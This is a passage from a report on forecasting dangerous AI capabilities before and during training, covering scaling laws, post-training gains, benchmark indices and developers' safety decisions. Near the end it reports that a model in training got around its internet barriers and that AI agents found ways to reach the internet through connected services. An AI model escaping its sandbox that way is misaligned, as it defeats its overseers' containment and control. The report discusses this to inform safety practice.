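The alarm could also be false. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models in conditions where induction could not develop. The alarm went off in all ten. These false alarms disappeared when the test required early improvement at the task as well as the internal signal. To use this test, a developer has to know what early improvement looks like, which is harder to know for hacking than for repeating a sequence.

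Howe's study is a single-author preprint about one simple ability. The previous-token head also formed before the ability in public models from three families, with up to about a billion parameters, but there were too few runs to test forecasts for individual seeds. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all other evidence for internal warning signs comes from researchers who studied a finished model, identified a structure and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints.

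For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows which structure to look for. To measure the false alarm rate, a developer would also need training runs in which the ability never appears, but companies usually train each frontier model only once. Howe suggests producing such runs deliberately, by removing the training data that the ability requires or by using an architecture that cannot support it.

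## Predicting what post-training will add

Most of the forecasts so far stop at the end of pretraining. The models people use have also gone through post-training, and many of the skills an agent needs appear only then. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, post-training raised the success rate from 5 to 30 per cent. The difference can be larger in programming. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each solution. Five of them solved none of the problems before post-training and between 39 and 81 per cent after it.

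Models with identical pretraining can also differ widely in capability after post-training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with various settings to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Under one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling on its success rate from 52 to 61 per cent. A forecast based on pretraining alone would be the same for both versions, so the developer also has to forecast what post-training will add.

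### Expressing gains as extra compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of training compute that would give the same improvement. Write $S_0(C)$ for the score of an ordinary model trained with compute $C$, and $S_1(C)$ for its score with the improvement. The gain is

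$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}, \qquad \text{where } S_0(C') = S_1(C).$$

In one of their cases, a second model chose the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Training that model to judge every step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. Using about 200 times the pretraining compute raised it by 20 points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the compute-equivalent gain is $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

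Davidson and colleagues collected published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning data. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from models of the GPT-3 and early GPT-4 period and companies have since made many of the techniques part of ordinary post-training. The gains also varied by task. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic with about a twentieth of the training compute, but its translation tool gave no significant improvement.

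Multiplying the gains from several techniques can overstate their combined gain. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score. Web access also adds 10 points, so its gain is equivalent to using 10 times the compute. Choosing the best of several answers adds 7 points, equivalent to about 5 times the compute. If the two techniques together add 17 points, their combined gain is about 50 times, the product of the two. But if both mostly correct the same factual errors, they might add only 12 points together, for a combined gain of about 16 times.

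Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains usually fall well below the product of the individual gains, though they had little data. In AlphaCode, a 2022 programming model, for example, five techniques together raised the share of problems solved from 6.7 to 12.4 per cent. With a sixth, which grouped similar solutions before choosing among them, the share was 12.2 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues' highest headline figure, a gain of more than 3,900 for OpenAI's InstructGPT, multiplies a gain of 30 from fine-tuning on human demonstrations by a further gain of 130 from reinforcement learning on human ratings. They measured the second gain on top of the first, which avoids counting the same improvement twice. But multiplying the gains still assumes that they are the same for models of every size, whereas some techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, usually help larger models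 more. The figure is also based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training rewarded. On many other language tests, the training brought no improvement.

A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on a particular test. For agents, the measure often cannot be calculated. If no amount of pretraining would let a bare model browse the web or run code, no value of $C'$ exists.

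### Testing base models at the decisive step

Yu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tried to predict which base models would make good programming agents after post-training. Running the base models on whole tasks did not work. Five of the six scored zero. The other, Qwen 3.5, solved 20 per cent of the tasks, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth. Yu and colleagues think the Qwen base model was probably more familiar with the format of agents' records.

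They therefore let stronger agents do most of each task. They recorded successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, then replayed the runs and tested the code at different points. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass:

$$T^* = \min\{T : \text{the code after step } T \text{ passes the tests}\}.$$

For example, an agent might read files in steps 1 to 6, write a partial fix in step 7, look up a function in step 8 and complete the fix in step 9. Step 9 is the decisive step, and the base model receives the record of steps 1 to 8.

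From this point, Yu and colleagues tested base models in three ways. One was to measure the probability that the model gives to the successful agent's next action. They expressed it in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_j \log_2 p(t_j \mid \text{all earlier text}),$$

where the $t_j$ are the tokens of the action and $|B|$ is its length in bytes. Lower is better, and dividing by bytes allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. They left out tokens that only format a tool call, since a base model may know how to fix the code without knowing the format. In one set of results, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.149 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.092. For an action of 100 bytes, these scores correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 31,000 and 1 in 590.

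A base model may assign a high probability to a correct action but be unable to tell it from a nearly identical wrong one. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the model a multiple-choice question with the successful action and three alternatives, written by other models, that failed the tests. Finally, they had the base model finish the task from the decisive step several times. It succeeded if any attempt passed the tests, even if its fix differed from the recorded one.

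They compared the resulting rankings of ten base models with the rankings of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The columns show where the agents' records came from. DeepSWE is a separate set of programming tasks.

| Test of the base model | Records from DeepSWE | Records from SWE-bench Verified |
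|---|---|---|
| Probability of the successful action | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Choice among four actions | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Success in 16 continuations | 0.952 | 0.988 |

Yu and colleagues highlight the higher figure in each row: 0.964, 0.903 and 0.988. If there are no ties, the correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. With ten models, 0.988 means that two neighbours have swapped places, and three such swaps would give 0.964.

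Ordinary programming tests did much worse. The correlation for HumanEval, the set of short problems that OpenAI used in its GPT-4 forecast, was −0.394. With ten models, a correlation of this size could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to use HumanEval to choose a base model for an agent. The best ordinary test, which asks models to complete code using other files in the same project, had a correlation of 0.830.

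Ten pairs of models is a small sample, and their scores after post-training ranged from 39 to 81 per cent, which makes them easier to rank than models with similar scores. A flawed test can also produce a high correlation. The average score on APTBench, an earlier multiple-choice benchmark, correlated at 0.879 with post-training performance, although Yu and colleagues judged 43 per cent of the programming questions they audited to be invalid. Their own tests predicted performance on command-line tasks somewhat less well, with correlations from 0.796 to 0.930.

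A correct ranking also doesn't tell a developer what the scores will be. Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models the same fine-tuning and got scores of 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 per cent. The public versions ranked in the same order but scored 7 to 10 points higher. A developer judging whether a planned agent will cross a danger threshold needs the score as well as the rank.

The tests also require a pretrained model, so they can help a developer decide whether to post-train a model as an agent, but not whether to pretrain it in the first place. A developer could get an earlier answer by running the tests on the small models of a scaling ladder and extrapolating to the larger model. This would resemble the replay method that van Adrichem and colleagues suggested for hinted scaling laws. However, Yu and colleagues compared only finished base models, and their method requires that some existing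 agent has completed each task.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yu and colleagues chose these tests because of coverage. A base model has good coverage if it gives good solutions enough probability for later training to find and reinforce them. Average success rate can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose model A solves each problem in 10 per cent of attempts, while model B solves half the problems in 40 per cent of attempts and never solves the rest. Model B has the higher average, at 20 per cent. But if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions reliable, model A could approach 100 per cent, while model B could not exceed 50.

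Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mainly sharpens what the base model can already do. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly sharpens, because trained models did better with a few attempts per problem but base models caught up or overtook them with many. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) lists several later studies that support this view, and notes that base models already show habits such as backtracking and checking their work. However, a 2025 study called ProRL reported that longer training let a small model find solutions that its base model could not.

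Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found support for both sides. They trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave each version up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. In mathematics, training usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on a set of coding contests.

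Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected from sharpening. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that training added new methods, because 16 answers can easily miss a rare one. A method used in 2 per cent of the base model's answers would have a 72 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample.

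A simplified model by Cheng and colleagues shows how reinforcement learning could widen or narrow coverage without creating anything new. In this model, training keeps the set of strategies $S$ that it favours, preserves the base model's relative preferences among them, and drops the rest. If $M$ is the set of strategies that work on a new problem, the trained model chooses a working one with probability

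$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the base model gives to a set of strategies. Suppose the base model uses three strategies with probabilities of 60, 39 and 1 per cent, and only the rarest works on the new problem. If training drops the most common strategy, the probability of the working one rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent, and the chance of solving the problem in 100 attempts rises from 63 to 92 per cent. If training drops the rarest strategy, both fall to zero.

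The dispute is therefore hard to settle by counting solved problems, since any finite number of attempts can miss a rare ability. A safety forecast may not need to settle it. An attacker has little use for an ability that a base model shows once in a million attempts, but if training makes it work half the time, it is dangerous whether or not it counts as "new". Coverage is still a useful warning sign, because an ability that already appears occasionally is a good candidate for reinforcement. Failing to find an ability is weaker evidence of safety. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's BoxNet result 17 points above the 34 per cent that a developer might have taken as its ceiling.

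### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Developers also need to know how much reinforcement learning to expect, since they have used far more of it over time. According to Khatri and colleagues, the amount of compute OpenAI spent on it grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do the training) to study how performance grows with this compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

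$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the starting success rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose $R_0$ is 30 per cent, $A$ is 65 per cent and $B$ is 1.7. The success rate is 47.5 per cent at $C_{\text{mid}}$, about 57 per cent with twice that compute, 62 per cent with four times and 64 per cent with ten times. A forecaster with data only from before the midpoint would know little about the ceiling, $A$.

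In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolated to 100,000. The fitted ceiling was 64.5 per cent, and refitting the curve to the whole run gave 65.5. The ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points across three repeats of a smaller run, so an error of one point is within the normal variation between runs. The choice of formula mattered, because a power law fitted to the same first half predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent. The curve also extrapolated well for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

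These forecasts covered a twofold or threefold increase in compute, whereas pretraining forecasts have covered increases of hundreds or thousands of times. They predicted success on mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems, and they held only for stable recipes. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Early results can also favour the wrong recipe. For example, allowing longer answers or processing more problems at once slowed progress at first but led to a higher performance ceiling.

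Cheng and colleagues tested the same curve in 2026 against a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $b$ and the reference compute $C_{\text{ref}}$ are fitted constants. They report that Meta had found gains of this kind in the training scores of its Muse Spark model. Over the first 200 training steps, both laws fitted almost perfectly. Cheng and colleagues then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, which has no ceiling. The run that also included programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. A close fit to the early data therefore did not show which law would hold.

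Forecasts over this range were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning. Training on the same mathematics problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. A smooth curve on the training tasks is weak evidence of how an ability left out of the training, such as hacking, will change.

All of these curves require a pretrained model on which reinforcement learning has already begun. A forecast before pretraining would need a law that connects pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues left to future work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes a step towards such a law, using very small models of ten sizes and 11 levels of pretraining compute. At any size, models with more pretraining stayed ahead after supervised fine-tuning on puzzles,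 so a developer who keeps the post-training recipe fixed can expect better pretraining to help. If the recipe may change, the best scores of released models with similar pretraining compute give some idea of how well a model can perform after post-training.

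## Forecasting from models already released

Researchers outside a company cannot use its recipe to train a series of increasingly large models, but they can look up how hundreds of released models scored on public tests. Most of those models have been through post-training, so their scores already reflect much of what the methods in the previous section had to predict. Looking up scores also takes few resources, and a developer can use them to check a forecast from its own small models. But released models differ in data, design and training method as well as compute, so a forecaster has to find a pattern that holds despite these differences.

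### The best scores at each level of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. An average over released models would be too low, because many of them had mediocre post-training, while the single best model at each level of compute might be a fluke. They therefore fitted a curve meant to lie above 98 per cent of the scores:

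$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_{10} C)}}.$$

Here $C$ is pretraining compute, $y_0$ is the lower end of the curve, $L$ is the most it can rise, and $a$ and $b$ set where it rises and how steeply. The fitting method places the curve this high by penalising each point it lies below a model's score about 49 times as heavily as each point it lies above. With 100 models at the same compute, the penalties balance when two models are above the curve and 98 are below.

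The data came mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with open weights, and the researchers evaluated about 2,400 more models themselves. They estimated that with $10^{24}$ operations, models could reach 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions; 54 per cent on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard mathematics problems; and 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

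To see whether such curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 points of the intended 98 per cent. A shortfall of 2 points would still mean that twice as many models as intended had scored above the curve. The average error across all six tests was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

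The boundary moved most on MATH Lvl 5, where newer models kept scoring above the curve, and to a lesser extent on IFEval. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Lvl 5 between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Some of both increases probably comes from compute, since developers can train a model of a given size on more data. Even so, a forecast based on early mathematics scores would have been far too low.

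These checks also covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so they show how well a curve predicts later models of similar scale. A developer planning its largest training run yet has to extend the curve beyond the data.

A curve fitted near the top of the scores is especially sensitive to contamination, because a model that has trained on the test questions is likely to be among the best 2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in the 2025 AIME competition. Using 90 models, they predicted AIME scores from an older mathematics test and checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. The later models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant ($P = 0.15$), so modest contamination remains possible.

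### Using test scores in place of compute

Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used for their strongest models, and some model families gain more capability from the same amount than others. The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues deal with both problems by replacing compute with the common components, described earlier, that they extracted from models' scores on standard tests.

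Within a family $f$, the components $S_m$ of model $m$ rise roughly in line with the logarithm of its training compute $C_m$:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f,$$

where $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently the family turns compute into ability. The same components then predict the score $Y_m$ on a new test, whatever family the model belongs to:

$$Y_m \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha)}},$$

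with $\beta$ and $\alpha$ fitted to models that have already taken the test.

Model families differ greatly in compute efficiency. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.52 for Llama 2 models but by only 0.13 for OPT, an older family. According to the fitted lines, an OPT model would need more than 100 times as much compute to match a Llama 2 model trained with $10^{23}$ operations, so a single curve against compute cannot fit both families well.

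Ruan and colleagues fitted their laws to weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The table compares the typical (root mean square) errors with those of a forecast based on compute alone.

| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from common components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
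| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions again held up well, which makes it less likely that they had tuned their method to known results.

The paper left out the top tenth of models, including GPT-4, on two collections of agent tasks and predicted their scores from the rest. The typical error was about 1.5 points on one collection and 6 on the other, but each figure depends on very few models. Programming scores were among the most useful predictors for both collections.

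All of these predictions used the stronger model's own scores on standard tests. An outsider can therefore use this method to predict how a finished model will probably do on a test it has not taken. A planned model has no scores yet, so its developer first has to predict its components from compute, which requires $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ for the new recipe. The developer could estimate these from a few small models, or assume that the new family will resemble an old one. Ruan and colleagues say that their laws mainly suit the study of post-training and do not carry over directly to pretraining decisions.

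### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced earlier, reduces a model's scores to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, and Epoch AI now uses a version that also estimates the uncertainty in each model's value. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(K_m - D_b)}},$$

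where $K_m$ is the model's index value, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model should score 50 per cent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But a model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI, because their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21.

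Epoch estimates all these values together from the scores alone, without release dates or compute. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on it. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates their difficulty, because few models have done well on them yet.

In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length. Among models without such training, the rate was 6 points a year. If the trend continues, a new leading model on 1 January 2027 would have a value of about 170, with a 90 per cent interval from 166 to 176. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 170 should score 62 per cent, and models within the interval should score between 53 and 76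 per cent.

This forecast is for the best model anyone releases around that date, so a developer still has to judge whether its own model will be at the frontier. The developer must also allow for specialisation, such as Claude models' strength at agentic tasks.

A developer that knows its planned compute could forecast the index from compute instead of from the date, but the relationship between the two changes as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given index value falls about sixfold each year. Their estimate depends on three families of Llama models, and the uncertainty ranges from almost no fall to a fiftyfold one. A forecast that ignored this progress would probably be too low.

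### Forecasts that came out too low

Ho and colleagues tested what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, by extending the index's trend. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They chose this date as the worst case because every later model that set a new record was a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning training shows the same problem with intervals. In mid-December 2024 its 90 per cent interval ran from 129 to 139, but o1, released that month, scored 143. Such an interval is based on the usual scatter around a trend, so it cannot account for a training method introduced after the trend formed.

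A forecaster can look for signs that the trend has changed. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but on average it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations in which nothing had changed. Even with several years of real data, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did not establish which curve the trend follows. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning training predicted best, but several curves that steepen continuously did nearly as well. The lines and curves would give very different forecasts a few years ahead.

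The trend has held up better since then. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated progress at 0.55 units a year on their own scale (interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly 13 points a year on Epoch's present scale (interval 11 to 16). The best index value rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year.

Expert panels have also underestimated models on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Their forecast for 2026 was that models would score 14 per cent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but models reached 33 per cent. Within months, models' hacking ability had also outpaced the trend that UK AISI published in February 2026.

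### Forecasts for software agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025), one of the most detailed public forecasts, compares six methods for predicting benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly from either compute or release date. The other four first use compute or release date to predict a measure of general ability, then use that measure to predict the score. The measure is either the first principal component of many test scores or an Elo rating based on people's votes between pairs of models' answers.

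Pimpale and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves only to models on the frontier. For example, when forecasting from release dates, they left out any model that an earlier one had outscored. After testing the methods on past results, they chose to predict Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from those ratings.

The forecast scores for early 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software problems, were 54 per cent with weak elicitation and 87 per cent with strong elicitation. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, they were 55 and 66 per cent. Stronger elicitation raised the SWE-bench Verified forecast by 33 points for models from the same period.

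Anthropic reported a score of about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is far above the forecast for weak elicitation and 6 points below the forecast for strong elicitation. A company's own result is closer to the strong condition, so the strong-elicitation forecast was somewhat too high. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that it might be too low because they had not allowed for models using more computation at test time.

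The forecast was close to the reported score, but flaws in the benchmark make even this comparison uncertain, and neither figure is a reliable measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems (about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only 84 per cent, so the forecast of 87 may have been impossible to reach legitimately. But OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which would raise their scores.

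Forecasts about people using AI can overshoot by much more. In the laboratory trial described earlier, experts and experienced forecasters expected about five times as many novices with AI to complete the core tasks as actually did. They had much less evidence than forecasters of benchmark scores, who can usually consult dozens of earlier results.

### Abilities with few public scores

Dangerous abilities, such as attacking a whole network or manipulating a chosen person, also often have public scores for only a few models. Evaluators have good reason to keep these tests private, since models could be trained on published questions. An outsider can try to predict these abilities from a general index, but with so few models the relationship can look stronger than it is.

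Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they predicted METR's time horizons from benchmark scores. The index accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, accounted for 97 per cent, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, so the researchers did not conclude that FrontierMath was the better predictor. For 20 of their 38 benchmarks, fewer than five models had both a benchmark score and a time horizon, which was too few for any fit.

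Not every ability improves at the index's present rate. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. Those three consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, though it also had little data from before reasoning models. Many hacking tasks are also easy to check automatically, so hacking may well follow the faster trend. Persuasion and practical help in a laboratory are much harder to check, and outsiders have little basis for assuming either rate for those abilities.

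## Using forecasts and tests to decide about a training run

A developer with forecasts from its own small models and other companies' released models still has to decide whether to start the training run and what to have ready if it does. In its 2024 protocol for testing autonomous agents, METR proposed separate limits on a model's capability score for keeping its weights, using it internally, releasing it, and building an improved version. For each action, the developer chooses an acceptable probability of catastrophe and estimates how capable a model would have to be to cause one. It then raises the measured score to allow for further scaling and better elicitation, and compares the result with the limit. For building an improved version, the adjusted score is a forecast, because the developer has to know beforehand whether the new weights will be safe to possess.

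In METR's example of a risk tolerance, a company that limits its lifetime chance of causing a catastrophe to less than 1 per cent may have to keep the chance from its next few increases in scale below 0.1 per cent.

The measured score is also uncertain. If a developer needs to be 95 per cent confident that a model is below a limit, and the confidence interval includes the limit, METR's rule is to run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the limit. Each repeat increases the chance that an interval will fall below the limit by luck, so a developer who stops at the first good result has to correct for that.

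### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the doubling times. A developer's best model has a time horizon of 12 hours, and its successor will be ready in 180 days. The developer has decided that a model with a horizon above 40 hours would need safeguards that the developer does not yet have.

Horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. If the 196-day doubling time holds, the new model's expected horizon is 23 hours. It is 34 hours with a doubling time of four months and 49 hours with one of 89 days. Whether the forecast is above the limit therefore depends on which doubling time is used.

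A single expected value also hides the chance of a miss. Suppose the developer's past forecasts were off by a standard deviation $\sigma$ of half a doubling, which means that about two-thirds of them were within a factor of 1.4 of the result. If the errors follow a normal distribution when measured in doublings, the probability of passing the limit $L$ is

$$P(H > L) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\log_2(L/H_0) - T/D}{\sigma}\right),$$

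where $H_0$ is the present horizon, $T$ the time until the new model, $D$ the doubling time and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution.

The elicitation gap adds a second error. Suppose a better scaffold and a larger token budget would have raised the present model's horizon from 12 hours to 18. Every forecast would then rise by half.

| Doubling time | Expected horizon | Chance of passing 40 hours | Expected horizon with better elicitation | Chance of passing 40 hours |
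|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 23 hours | 5% | 34 hours | 32% |
| 4 months | 34 hours | 32% | 51 hours | 76% |
| 89 days | 49 hours | 72% | 73 hours | 96% |

At the middle rate, missing this much ability in the tests is as serious as overlooking 70 days of progress.

The developer can turn its tolerance for error into a safety margin. To keep the chance of passing the limit to 5 per cent, the expected horizon must be no higher than

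$$H_{\max} = L \times 2^{-1.645\,\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma$ at half a doubling, this is about 23 hours. If the tests already showed the model's full ability, only the slowest trend meets it, and by a small margin.

Recent evidence gives some reason to distrust the slowest trend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In the example, doubling the slowest rate of progress would raise the forecast from 23 to 43 hours.

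The uncertainty in real measurements would make the decision harder still. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's interval for it included the 40-hour limit. With an interval that wide, METR's rule would require the developer to treat even its existing model as above the limit until it had better data.

### Tests during the run

Developers can correct a bad forecast by testing the model during training, while there is still time to act. METR compared companies' safety policies and found that they typically include tests during training as well as before and after release.

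A developer can space the tests by compute, for example at every fourfold increase, the step that METR used in its protocol, but would then need extra tests late in training. A developer usually uses compute at a fairly steady rate, so in a 180-day run, tests at a sixteenth, a quarter and all of the planned compute would fall on days 11, 45 and 180. The last gap would cover three-quarters of the run.

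The safety margin has to cover whatever the model gains between tests. If the margin is a factor $m$ and the horizon keeps growing at the usual rate, the longest safe gap is

$$\tau = D\log_2 m.$$

For a margin of 1.5, this is 115 days at the slowest of the three rates and 52 days at the fastest. Testing uses up part of that time. An outside evaluation of 20 business days takes about four weeks, which at the fastest rate leaves just over three weeks before the margin runs out. The developer could pause training during the tests, use quicker tests for most checks, or allow a larger margin.

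Before each test, the developer can briefly train a copy of the unfinished model as an agent, to account for the capabilities that post-training will add. The developer should also decide before testing what score would lead it to pause the training run.

Tests before release can miss problems that only long use reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model led to failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

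### OpenAI's decision about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, and it added protections without waiting to confirm this. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for all work involving the model. Many training and testing jobs did not meet the new standard and stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

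The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computation needed for the activity it covered.

OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which justified the precautions, but one case is not enough to estimate how often the same rule would raise a false alarm.

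However, the decision came only after preliminary evidence from a model that already existed, and OpenAI had to interrupt work because the necessary protection was not ready. The company had acted on a more general expectation before. *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief (Coulton, 2025), reported that in December 2025 the company was already assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking two months later. A similar assumption about the Critical level in early 2026 might have given OpenAI time to strengthen its systems before it needed them for Astra.

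OpenAI stopped work again that September, after a model in training got around the barriers between it and the internet. It halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then resumed training without internet access. Its AI agents had searched for weaknesses in the services still connected to its training systems and found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A developer therefore has to test its safeguards, as well as its models, before relying on those safeguards in a decision.

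### What developers require of themselves

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same month, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

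The guidelines focus on preventing and containing bad behaviour. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they recommend, for example, tracking whether models recognise tests and setting levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. They cover only reinforcement learning, which starts after pretraining, so a developer could follow them without forecasting a model's capabilities before it exists.

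OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's practice as of November. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Training is part of the research stage, so these reviews do not determine whether training begins. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee them.

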